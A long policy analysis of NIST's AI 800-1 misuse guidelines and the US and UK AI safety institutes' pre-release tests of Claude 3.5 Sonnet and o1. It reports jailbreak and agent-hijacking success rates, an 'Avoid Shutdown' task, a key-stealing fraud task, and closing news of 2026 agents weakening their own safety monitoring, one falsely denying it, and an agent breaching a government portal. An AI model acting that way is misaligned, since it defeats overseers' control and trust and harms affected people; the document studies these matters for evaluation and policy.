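In its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) proposed a more thorough reorganisation, with the objectives arranged by the stages of a model's life, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. NIST kept its seven objectives in the same order but added a diagram showing where each one falls in a model's life. It also rearranged the first objective, so that a developer now estimates a model's abilities before writing threat profiles. The estimate came last in the first draft, although it is hard to guess how criminals would use a model without some idea of what it can do.

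The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) praised the draft but asked for a mechanism for reporting misuse after release. NIST had already recommended sending verified reports to incident databases, and in January it added other model developers as recipients. The centre, part of a Washington think tank, also wanted the guidelines to address systems of many AI agents, where misuse of one could spread to the rest, but none of the practices in the second draft does so.

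MIRI and Stanford HAI both proposed further documents with guidance on dangers beyond misuse. A narrow first guideline could have been a sensible start if a second one, on loss of control, had followed.

Between the drafts, the institute spent much of its effort on two new appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and the other on cyber misuse. Together they are longer than the section that sets out the seven objectives. NIST called these subjects "high-priority public safety and national security domains". In a note to the chemical and biological appendix, NIST warns that some of its cross-references may not match the main text, which suggests that the appendix was drafted in a hurry, or at least separately.

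### A draft without a final version

NIST released the second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order. The consultation continued after the revocation. NIST updated the web page on 4 February and left the deadline for comments at 15 March. The guidelines also had a legal basis that Trump could not revoke, the National AI Initiative Act, which both drafts mention before the order.

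Even so, NIST appears never to have issued a final version. In March 2026, a year after the deadline, its website still listed the second draft as open for comment.

The guidelines are voluntary and nobody has to report following them, so it is hard to tell who uses the draft in 2026. Much of what they recommend has become normal practice among leading developers. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, describes five kinds of safeguard, all of which are in AI 800-1: filtering training data, further training afterwards, monitoring, access control and evaluation before release. This overlap is poor evidence of the draft's influence, because the institute had collected many of the draft's practices from the companies and researchers who were already developing them.

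NIST has since returned to parts of this subject in new documents, which use "SI", for super intelligence, where the older ones used "AI". On 24 November 2026 the institute's successor, CAISSI, released a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers how to measure "uplift", the extra help that people get from a model. Developers need this measurement to estimate marginal risk. Comments are open until 22 February.

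Earlier that month NIST published a report on a May workshop about managing AI incidents, which more than 400 people attended. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". NIST plans to update its guidance on responding to computer security incidents and may write new material for model developers. If the new material keeps the workshop's scope, it would cover some of the accidents that AI 800-1 left out.

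## Testing models for biological, chemical and cyber capability

The appendices that NIST added to AI 800-1 in January 2025 describe ways to test models for dangerous abilities. By then the institute had tried some of these methods on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1 before their release.

### Questions, tasks, experts and volunteers

The easiest test to run is a set of questions. Evaluators can ask a model thousands of them, and a computer can mark the answers if each question has one right answer. NIST considered open-ended questions closer to real use than multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer by ruling out the wrong options. A high score is hard to interpret, because a model that answers textbook questions correctly may still give poor advice in a laboratory. A low score on easy questions can be more informative, because it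 suggests that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

In an agent task, the model gets a goal, a computer and some tools, so evaluators can see whether it can do a job, not just describe one. This takes more work than a set of questions, because evaluators have to build the environment and then read the logs to find out whether a failure came from the model or from their own software.

Evaluators can also ask specialists to judge the model. A virologist might request a laboratory procedure and assess whether it would work, or talk to the model as a malicious person might. Specialists can notice dangers that nobody thought to write a question about. But they are scarce and may disagree, so NIST suggested a common format and fixed criteria. An expert may also get better answers from a model than a beginner would, and NIST acknowledged that methods of correcting for the expert's own contribution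 were immature.

Uplift studies provide the most direct evidence by comparing people who have the model's help with people who do not. In biology, participants may do tasks on a computer, plan a whole process on paper, or do harmless laboratory work. Laboratory studies are the most informative and the most expensive, since they need facilities, safety oversight and enough participants to rule out a worrying effect.

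NIST advised that participants in these studies should have about as much skill as the people in the threat profile, and that evaluators should test that skill rather than rely on self-reports. The two groups must not share information. Participants need time to learn to use the model and several attempts at each task, because people typically improve a lot after their first failures. Evaluators should look at the best performers as well as the average, since a few novices who do extremely well could be a serious danger even if most gain little.

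A developer that cannot afford a laboratory study of its own model can compare it with a proxy model that has already been tested in one. In NIST's example, a laboratory study finds that model A gives significant help with making viruses. The developer of model B then finds that B does much worse than A on questions about laboratory problems, and concludes that B's risk is manageable. But B could do much worse than A and still be dangerous. The comparison would be more reassuring if the study had found that A gave little help.

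### Why a computer can mark a hacking test

Hacking takes place on computers, so evaluators can set a model a realistic task in a sealed environment without endangering anyone. In a common format called "capture the flag", evaluators hide a random string of characters, the flag, on a target machine, and the model has to break in and find it. A program then checks whether the model has submitted the right string. To test whether a model can find software flaws, evaluators can compare its list with a list of flaws they already know about. Once they have built a test, they can run it hundreds of times without an expert present.

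A model may write a convincing biological procedure that fails in the laboratory, and it can take trained people weeks to find out. Evaluators cannot safely work with a dangerous organism, so they use a harmless proxy task, test a single step, or ask experts whether the advice looks right. These experts need to understand weapons as well as biology. NIST said another AI system could grade answers against criteria, but warned that this could add errors.

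Both cyber and biological testing have exceptions. Hackers often trick employees into giving up passwords, and a program cannot easily score a model's ability to do that because success depends on how a person responds. Some biological questions, such as how long a piece of DNA will be after a particular reaction, have one numerical answer that a computer can check.

Automatically marked tests can also be unrealistic. Capture-the-flag puzzles are smaller and simpler than real software, and their designers make sure they can be solved. NIST therefore recommended them mainly for comparing models. If a new model does worse on the puzzles than models already available, that is some evidence that it will not be much better than them at finding flaws in real programs.

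To get from a score to an estimate of harm, NIST suggested that evaluators consider whether a model automates work for attackers, raises their success rate or brings in new attackers. Suppose a model automates a job that takes up 20% of a criminal's time. Each attack then takes 80% as long, so the criminal can attempt 25% more of them (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). NIST warned that the true effect could be smaller, because each additional target may be harder to break into, or larger, because quicker attacks may attract more criminals.

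### Access by agreement

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and work with it on ways to evaluate and reduce risks. The institute planned to give the companies feedback jointly with its British counterpart, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

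The US institute's British partner already had some experience with this kind of work and its own private tests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said after the announcement that the company had worked with the British institute to test the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June.

The two bodies, known as US AISI and UK AISI, ran separate tests and helped each other interpret the results. Both used much the same simple method for agent tasks. Their software sent the model a task description, a list of tools and a record of all its actions so far. The model replied with its next command. The software ran the command on an isolated machine, added the result to the record and sent everything back. This continued until the model succeeded or reached a limit, such as 100 messages.

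Before the main tests, staff ran trials on practice tasks and read the logs. If a model had failed because it misunderstood the instructions or a tool was broken, they fixed the problem. Without this step, they might have mistaken a fault in their own software for a model's lack of ability.

### Two models, two reports

Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and four weeks later US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published the results of their tests on it. The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The institutes compared the model with the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and, in some tests, o1-preview, an early version of o1.

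In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on o1 itself and added the upgraded Claude to the models they compared it with. They did not test o1's safeguards, and the version they used lacked some of the protections planned for the public release.

The table gives the main scores outside biology and safeguards. For the hacking scores, a task counts as solved if the model succeeded in any of ten attempts. The other scores are averages for a single attempt.

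| Test | Claude (November) | Best comparison model | o1 (December) | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 hacking puzzles | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking, non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: hacking, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning programs | 57% | 46% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
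| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Two of these figures differ from others in the same reports. The November summary gives 48% for the best comparison model at improving machine-learning programs, but the scores on the nine tasks average 46%. In the December report, o1's apprentice-level score is 46% in the summary and 36% in the main text. There were 13 tasks at that level. Six successes would make 46% and no whole number would make 36%, so 46% is probably correct.

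Neither model was a large advance on its competitors. The upgraded Claude was slightly ahead in most tests but slightly behind on the American hacking puzzles. The best result for o1 was on those puzzles, but it trailed the upgraded Claude at software engineering and the easier British hacking tasks.

#### Hacking

The American puzzles came from Cybench, a public collection taken from four professional competitions. Counting single attempts, the institute found that the upgraded Claude succeeded 26.5% of the time and o1 34.5%. Whether one attempt or ten is the better measure depends on the attack. Someone looking for flaws in a program on their own computer can fail nine times with little consequence, but an intruder in a closely watched network may have only one chance.

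The competitions had recorded how long the first human team took to solve each puzzle. No model solved any of the 16 puzzles that had taken the first team more than 75 minutes.

Britain's institute used 47 tasks, 32 of which its own staff and outside experts had developed privately. The upgraded Claude did slightly worse on the private tasks, possibly because some of the public ones had been in its training data, but there were too few tasks to be sure.

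Experts rated each task by the skill it required. A technical non-expert might be a software engineer who knows little about security, and an apprentice has one to three years of professional experience in the field. At apprentice level, the upgraded Claude solved five of 14 tasks, one more than the original version.

UK AISI staff also gave Claude hints on some of the tasks it had failed. On one hard task, it regularly found two of the three flaws but showed no sign of being able to exploit the third, even with more hints. On another, it failed even when staff gave it the correct strategy and a partly written program. A little help from a human partner would therefore not have been enough.

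#### Biology

The American institute used five parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. These parts had 1,166 questions in total on reading DNA and protein sequences, planning genetic experiments, correcting laboratory procedures, and interpreting figures and tables. Experts with doctorates had already answered the questions, so the institute could compare the models with people.

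The upgraded Claude did about as well as the experts on tables and slightly better on sequences, but clearly worse on the other three parts. Without the software a biologist would normally use, it did worse than the experts on sequences, so an evaluation that left out such tools would have underestimated what a user could achieve with the model.

The experts also outperformed o1 on most of the questions, again except those about tables. But when the institute asked o1 each question about genetic experiments 20 times and took its most common answer, o1 matched the experts. The institute did not repeat this with the 600 sequence questions because of the cost.

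In December, US AISI also rewrote some of the multiple-choice sequence questions as open-ended ones. Scores generally fell, which suggests that the multiple-choice format had helped the models. However, the marking was strict. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 instead of 379, and might still have been useful to a researcher.

These results all concerned ordinary research skills. US AISI did not test either model's knowledge of biological weapons in these evaluations, and UK AISI decided not to publish its biological findings. In the report on o1, US AISI wrote that it was still uncertain how the model's abilities would translate into real risks. It lacked better question sets and laboratory studies showing what people could do with a model's help.

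#### Software and AI development

The institutes tested software skills partly because a model that cannot carry out a cyberattack might still help someone build a model that can. They also wanted to know how much AI could speed up its own development.

In the American tests, the model received a machine-learning program and had to make it more accurate or faster. One task was to identify sea animals in underwater photographs. A score of 0% meant no improvement over the starting program, and 100% meant matching the best human result. The upgraded Claude scored higher than the original, but the difference was not statistically significant.

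The British tests ranged from five-minute tasks to tasks that would take an expert several hours. Models did well on many of the short tasks. They almost always failed to repair a faulty training run, and none wrote a program that removed duplicates from a large dataset fast enough. Staff noticed that the upgraded Claude tended to try the first reasonable idea without testing it on a small sample.

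In its tests of o1, UK AISI listed a set of tasks called "Avoid Shutdown" under software engineering. The agent had to ensure that a program would write a certain value to a file after the agent had been shut down, even if an adversary tried to stop it. The upgraded Claude succeeded in 21% of attempts and o1 in 11%. With ten attempts at each version of the task, the figures rose to 71% and 57%. The models were instructed to do this, so the results measure only their ability.

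Some of o1's scores may have been too low. The version that the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its output, and they only partly fixed these problems. On tasks that required noticing when a tool gave faulty results, o1 succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 73% for o1-preview. It would be surprising if the newer model were so much worse.

#### Safeguards

The upgraded Claude normally refused harmful requests. When the American institute made such requests directly, 98% of the replies got the lowest score for helpfulness. Both institutes then tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Most of these jailbreaks were public or variations on public methods.

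The American institute scored replies from 1 for useless to 5 for exceptionally helpful. With each of the four jailbreaks it tried, at least half the replies scored 4 or 5. The British institute used a prompt it had developed against the original Claude. The unchanged prompt worked on the upgraded model 78% of the time on one set of harmful questions, and on 98% of them within five attempts. It did not noticeably reduce the model's ability to answer difficult science questions, so an attacker would not have had to settle for a less capable model.

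With a simple template, the upgraded Claude also went along with 84% of harmful agent tasks, up from 13% without it. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. Both institutes noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other public models.

The American scores came from an automatic grader, an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude without the usual refusals. US AISI compared the grader's scores with its staff's on 50 replies. The scores matched exactly on 32 and were within one point on 47. Since the staff had adjusted the grader's instructions to match their scores on those same 50 replies, the scores would probably match less often on new ones. The jailbreaks had such a large effect that a difference of one point would not change the main finding.

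The institutes warned that none of the results showed whether a model was safe or fit for release. They also warned that the testing periods were short and that users with more time would probably find better techniques. Companies got the initial findings before release and made their own decisions.

### How much 40 puzzles can prove

On the American hacking puzzles, o1 solved 18 out of 40 within ten attempts, and the upgraded Claude solved 14. To judge whether o1 was really better, it helps to ask how much the scores might have changed with a different set of similar puzzles. The usual measure of this is the standard error. When a model either solves a puzzle or does not, the standard error used in the report on o1 works out as

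√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*N* − 1))

where *p* is the share solved and *N* is the number of puzzles. For o1 this is

√(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 39) ≈ 0.080

or 8 percentage points. For Claude it is 7.6 points. A range of two standard errors on either side contains the true success rate about 95% of the time. That range runs from 29% to 61% for o1 and from 20% to 50% for Claude, so there is a large overlap.

If the models had faced separate sets of puzzles, the standard error of the difference between them would have been

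√(8.0² + 7.6²) ≈ 11 points

which is more than the 10-point difference itself. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much more than a third of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at the usual 5% significance level, the institute would have needed about 375 puzzles for each model.

But the models faced the same puzzles, which makes the comparison more informative. According to US AISI and UK AISI, o1 solved every puzzle that any of the other models solved. It must therefore have solved all 14 of Claude's and four more. The 36 puzzles on which the two had the same result do not help to separate them. Of the four that do, o1 won all four. If each model had an even chance of winning such a puzzle, the chance that one of them would win all four is

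2 × 0.5⁴ = 12.5%

This is better evidence for o1 than the overlapping ranges suggest, but it still falls short of the usual 5% standard, which six wins out of six would have met.

None of these calculations accounts for changes in the test itself. The upgraded Claude scored 57% at improving machine-learning programs in November and 49% in December, while the original version fell from 46% to 30%. Between the two reports, the institute changed the message and time limits and how models submitted their work. The upgraded Claude's November score was nine points above o1's December score, but the two models scored about the same on the December test.

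### Who had the expertise

Developers seldom know who is trying to make a weapon or what has stopped them so far. In the appendix on chemistry and biology, NIST recommended that developers get this information from government departments, which could supply threat profiles and advise on which findings were too sensitive to publish.

For its test of o1, the institute also brought in specialists from the National Security Agency and from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security. They read records of the hacking attempts and gave their views on how realistic the puzzles were and how the models might perform in real operations. Experienced reviewers can recognise a promising attack that failed because of a small mistake, which a program that only checks whether the model found the flag would miss.

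In November 2024 the institute formalized this kind of cooperation by setting up and chairing a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). The first members came from the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. They were to work together on new tests and share technical knowledge on subjects including nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

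The Energy Department was especially important for nuclear weapons. Much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so the institute could not have compiled a public set of questions as it did for biology, and even a list of a model's mistakes might help someone. The order had assigned tests of models' nuclear capability to the Energy Department, and neither of the joint reports includes one.

### Specialised models and hijacked agents

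The specialised models that AI 800-1 leaves out, such as those that design proteins, need different tests because evaluators cannot test them through conversation. Such a model may output a design for a new molecule, and evaluators may have to make the molecule to find out whether the design works.

In October 2024 the institute asked the public how to assess and reduce the risks of these models. It wanted to know which existing tests were useful, how developers could prevent misuse without obstructing research, and what might happen when people combined specialised models with general-purpose ones. For example, a chatbot might help a novice operate a design tool that only experts could use before. The comment period closed in early December, about seven weeks before Trump revoked the order.

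In January 2025 the institute published a study of agent hijacking. Suppose a person asks an AI agent to summarise their email, and one of the messages contains hidden instructions to send the person's files to a stranger. An agent that cannot distinguish its user's instructions from other text it reads may follow the hidden instructions. The attacker does not need an account with the AI company or any access to the model.

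The institute used AgentDojo, a public test that simulates office work, travel booking, messaging and banking, to test an agent running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute added more serious attacks, such as running harmful programs and stealing large amounts of data. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The British institute's red team then helped develop new attacks, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks that the team had not used for practice.

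An evaluator who used only the old attacks would have thought the agent fairly safe. The average success rate also rose from 57% to 80% when the institute tried each attack 25 times. Attackers can usually repeat an attempt easily, so 80% is closer to what a user would face.

### DualChem and the newer benchmarks

Question sets become less useful as models improve. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (2026), Ellison, Lee and colleagues analysed which biology questions could still distinguish between models. They used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that jointly estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker. Many of the tasks were no longer informative. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks, which were also the ones thought to matter for real risks. A simple average over all questions would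 therefore hide some of the progress that evaluators most need to see.

The early tests had also left out most of chemistry. In February 2025 the institute signed a research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, and in October 2026 the partners produced their first benchmark, DualChem. The government chose the subject after Scale asked which area of national security to start with, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Sehwag's *Introducing DualChem* (2026) explained that government specialists advised on the benchmark's scope and question categories.

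DualChem has 600 questions on subjects including molecular design, synthesis and information handling. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Most earlier benchmarks in the field used plainly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise and refuse. DualChem's questions are ambiguous because the same answer could help a legitimate chemist or someone who wants to poison people.

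Scale tested about 30 leading models on DualChem. They typically answered around half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, the standard error of these scores is about 2 percentage points, compared with 8 for o1's score on the 40 hacking puzzles, so DualChem can detect much smaller differences between models.

The test also assessed models' judgement, which often differed from experts' on how serious a question's possible misuse was. When models recognised that an answer could be misused, they usually gave it anyway. Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, told FedScoop that she had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but the results did not show this. In 2024 the institutes had measured ability and safeguards with different sets of questions, so they could not have found this.

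Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train their models on them. This solves a problem with the public tests of 2024, but it also makes it hard for other researchers to check whether the questions are good.

*CyberDualEval* (2026) is a similar benchmark for hacking, though not the institute's work. It has 430 tasks based on software flaws, each in three phases: analysing the flaw, demonstrating it, and writing code to exploit it. It scores each reply by how much it reduces an attacker's remaining work. Its researchers also ran some tasks in working computer environments to check whether the models' code was correct, which is harder to do with a chemistry benchmark. They found that models did not distinguish well enough between low-risk and high-risk requests, much as Scale had found in chemistry.

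Scale intends DualChem to help measure how much a novice gains from a model, but a model's score on questions is only indirect evidence of that. A novice using a model that answers 67% of the questions correctly may not know which answers are wrong. An expert would be more likely to spot the errors, but would also need the help less. Evaluators would still need an uplift study to measure the gain directly.

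## The clause on evading human control, and what was done with it

The institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 for skill in biology, hacking and programming. Neither test had a section on the third danger in the order's definition, the evasion of human control. Several of the institute's papers mentioned the subject, and in October 2024 a presidential memorandum gave the institute a related task.

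### What the institute's own papers promised

In both drafts of AI 800-1, NIST quoted the order's full definition of a dual-use foundation model in a footnote and used it to define which models the guidelines covered. A model that was good at deceiving its developer would therefore have been covered, even if it was no use to terrorists or hackers. But the guidelines advised developers on keeping criminals away from their models, and quoting the clause did not commit the institute to any work on deception.

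In the second draft, NIST told developers to manage the risks that AI 800-1 left out, and referred them to its other guidance, including the generative AI profile. But the profile has no entry for loss of control either, so a developer would have found little advice on the subject in the two documents.

NIST did say it would add risks to the profile as "empirical evidence indicates additional risks", but it did not say who would collect the evidence. Few people outside the AI companies were collecting evidence on loss of control, so the institute was an obvious candidate.

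The strategic vision of May 2024 went further by including "risks to human oversight or control" among the things to test before a model's release. NIST described the vision as an outline of steps the institute planned to take, so the institute could postpone any of them without breaking a rule.

### The National Security Memorandum

On 24 October 2024, Biden signed the memorandum on AI and national security that he had promised in the order. Much of the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) deals with how defence and intelligence agencies should use AI, but section 3.3 is about managing the risks of AI. That section mentions "deliberate misuse and accidents", although the institute had excluded accidents from AI 800-1 three months earlier.

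Section 3.3(c) made the institute the government's main contact for voluntary testing of the most advanced models. The institute had to build a lasting ability to test them before release for risks relating to cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", among others.

Section 3.3(e) gave the institute 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to pursue tests of at least two models before their release, if companies cooperated. The tests had to assess whether a model could help with cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", or automate the development of other models that could do such things. The institute could add other risks.

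The memorandum names autonomy, and it required the institute to test for it, but Section 3.3 does not mention the evasion of human control. The two are different because an autonomous agent can finish a long job without help while doing exactly what its owner wants. Tests of autonomy still provide some evidence about control. A low score is reassuring, since a model that loses track of its work after twenty minutes is unlikely to keep up a deception for weeks, but a high score is little evidence of whether the model would try.

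The phrase "malicious behavior" could refer to the user's malice or the model's. It would cover a model that runs a fraud from start to finish on a criminal's instructions, and one that does so without instructions. The institute could therefore have met the requirement with another test of misuse.

The same section told the institute to issue guidance within 180 days on five topics:

- measuring abilities relevant to biological weapons, chemical weapons and automated cyberattacks
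- societal risks, such as people using models to harass or impersonate others
- preventing malicious or improper use
- testing whether protective measures work
- managing risk throughout a model's life

The list was open-ended but left out autonomy. The two appendices NIST added to AI 800-1 in January 2025 match the first topic almost exactly.

The memorandum also gave other agencies classified testing jobs that would complement the institute's work. None of them concerned autonomy.

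| Risk | Tests by the institute | Listed topic for its guidance | Classified work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | National Security Agency to be able to test within 120 days |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Joint plan within 210 days, Energy Department pilot within 270 |
| Nuclear weapons | No, the Energy Department leads | No | Energy Department to seek the ability to test within 120 days |
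| Autonomy | Yes | No | None assigned |

### What followed before January 2025

Trump took office 88 days after Biden signed the memorandum, when about half of the 180 days had passed. In that time the institute published two reports on its pre-release tests of two models, but only one of the models came out after the memorandum. Anthropic had released the other, the upgraded Claude, two days before the memorandum, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

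The programming tests of o1 partly met the memorandum's requirement on automating the development of dangerous models. But the institute had already given Claude much the same tests, so the memorandum cannot have prompted them.

The British half of the testing came closer to measuring autonomy. According to US AISI and UK AISI, the British institute had adapted just over half of its 14 groups of programming and reasoning tasks from METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own. These included the shutdown task and one that required the agent to build a fraudulent copy of an AI company's service to steal customers' access keys. The agent was following instructions in both tasks, so success showed that it could do these things but not whether it was inclined to.

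NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* calls the findings preliminary and mentions plans to broaden later tests. Neither institute's report on the two models includes a test of whether a model would evade oversight without being told to, though the institutes may have run such tests privately. The memorandum required the US institute to share its findings with officials and developers, and to send the president a yearly report, the first by 21 July 2025. It did not require the institute to publish the findings or the yearly reports.

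OpenAI (2024) reported in its system card for o1 that outside testers, working separately from the governments, had tested the same model for deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The methods may not have been good enough for a standards agency to recommend, but they would have given the institute a starting point.

### Three different jobs

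Whether the institute neglected loss of control depends partly on which of three jobs is meant: testing whether models could evade control, telling developers how to prevent it, or researching how to make models easier to control. It got furthest with testing, which it planned in May 2024 and which the memorandum partly required that October. By the following January it had published results on related skills, and the most relevant of these results were British.

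The institute did not add guidance on preventing AI from evading human control. A lack of tests explains this omission least well, because developers can take precautions against a danger they cannot measure. The institute could have advised them to limit what an agent can access, prevent the agent from controlling its monitoring system, and decide in advance who may shut the agent down.

A developer could adapt parts of AI 800-1 for this purpose. In the first draft, NIST suggested that companies log their employees' use of the riskiest models, to prevent insiders from misusing them. The same records could help investigators work out what an agent had done. But the developer would have had to think of this itself, and a log of employees' requests might miss much of what the agent did afterwards.

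The research assignment was the vaguest, since neither of its two clauses required a particular project. One directed the Commerce Department and seven other agencies to prioritize research on AI safety, which "may include" interpretability and formal methods (mathematical proofs that software behaves as specified). The other called for research on the security and reliability of "AI systems and controls". The institute had put interpretability on its research agenda in June 2024, but it appears to have published no results on the subject before Trump revoked the order. Its published research closest to the problem of AI evading human control was the January 2025 hijacking study, which dealt with an outsider taking control of an agent, not an agent escaping everyone's control.

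### Reasons to leave it for later

A measurement agency could reasonably hesitate to recommend a test that nobody had agreed on, but NIST did not hold biology to the same standard. In January 2025, it wrote that the best ways of evaluating abilities and measuring misuse risk "remain in flux", yet the same document had a long appendix on doing both for biological and chemical weapons. The lack of an agreed test is a better reason for not recommending tests of a model's inclination to evade human control than of its ability to do so, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Evaluators could have started with ability, as METR and the British institute did.

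NIST also works by consulting people, and it had fewer to consult about loss of control than about hacking. Professional associations, security companies and several federal agencies worked on hacking, while only a few small nonprofits and some teams inside AI companies worked on loss of control. In November 2025, CNAS (2025) still found that technical expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies, with the government "playing catch-up". If NIST had relied on those companies, it would have been asking them to set the test for their own products.

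That was a reason to build independent expertise, and organizations that already had some were easy to find. GovAI, IAPS and Apollo Research had written to NIST by early 2024, and the institute's British partner, UK AISI, listed autonomous capabilities among the things it evaluated.

A better excuse was that the models were still weak. On the British machine-learning tasks, which take an expert between one and six hours, o1 and the upgraded Claude each succeeded only 2% of the time. Agents this limited were unlikely to stay out of their developers' control for long. But weak models are the safest ones to practise on, and later evaluators can compare their results with the early scores. The memorandum called for the institute to help evaluate "near-future" systems as well as current ones.

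Finally, officials wanted tests for misuse, and the institute had only a few dozen staff to run them. Working on deception would have left them less time for work that other departments had asked for and could use at once. The memorandum weakens this argument because it shows that the White House also wanted tests of autonomy, but it arrived only in October and did not bring more staff. Limited resources were a good reason to put misuse first but a poor reason to leave loss of control out of the guidance altogether, since a few pages on precautions and unanswered questions would have taken little time to write.

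### Reasons to start early

The order named evasion of human control as a danger, which is the plainest argument for starting early. Until 24 October 2024, a defender of the institute could fairly reply that the drafters used this danger to define a type of model and attached no task to it. From then on, the institute had an explicit instruction to test for autonomy, but still none to test for deception.

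Critics can also point out that some tests already existed. They were crude, however. The British shutdown test had only 28 versions, so the standard error of the upgraded Claude's 21% score could be as large as

√(0.21 × 0.79 ÷ 27) ≈ 0.078

or about 8 percentage points. For o1's 11% it could be 6 points. The 10-point gap between the models may therefore mean very little. A standards agency would have wanted more tasks and a clearer account of what success on them implied. It could have begun by supplying those, since improving rough measurements is much of what NIST does.

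The strongest case for starting early is that good tests take time and money. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes the problem in hacking, where a computer can at least mark the answers. A company asked the evaluation firm EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular benchmark, using serious, undisclosed software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, or 10% to 20% of the institute's annual budget.

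Tests for loss of control would need realistic copies of the systems in which companies run their agents, though not secret software flaws. Suppose such a test takes 20 months to build and check. If the computing used for large models doubles every ten months, as CNAS estimated, the models at the end of the project would use four times as much as those at the beginning. An agency that waited for the first serious incident before starting would have no test for 20 months while models grew stronger.

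If work on a test starts early, the test may be useless by the time it is ready. Models may have become too good for it, or developers may have trained on the questions. One of Axios's interviewees suspects such training when every model scores 95%. The staff would still have learned how to run such tests, and they could put harder tasks into the same test environment.

### Control research under Trump

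The Trump administration returned to part of the subject in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. The White House science office led work on the plan and drew on more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science Committee (2026). AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists interpretability, evaluations and biosecurity among the plan's priorities.

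The plan's section on "AI Interpretability, Control, & Robustness", as quoted by Breaking Defense, says experts "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan proposed a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, and asked the Defense Department to work with Commerce and other departments on hackathons, events at which outside experts work on AI systems. According to the American Institute of Physics, it also made "fundamental advancements" in these fields a priority for the next federal strategy on AI research. The Institute for Law & AI expected all three measures to help make the most advanced AI more secure.

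The plan therefore took up the research and gave the lead to a defence agency. Its stated concern was predictability, since a commander wants to know that a system will do what it is supposed to do. That concern is broader and less alarming than deliberate deception, but the same research could address both, because a tool that explains a model's output might also reveal deception. The plan's research proposals still did not give developers the missing guidance on loss of control.

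Outside government, researchers were still working on basic definitions. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published a week after the plan, defined loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. Unlike the order's clause, this definition does not require deception, so it would cover a system that openly ignored its supervisors.

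Later that year, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguished degrees of loss of control. By then, the term was in a California law, a US Senate bill and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. NIST routinely works to get agreement on terms, and it could have started long before legislators needed them.

### The agent incidents of 2026

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In one case, an agent breached an Australian government health-insurance portal in June, and the government did not hear of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely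 unacceptable".

On 20 October OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the agents might have been harmlessly over-persistent in trying to finish their work, but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

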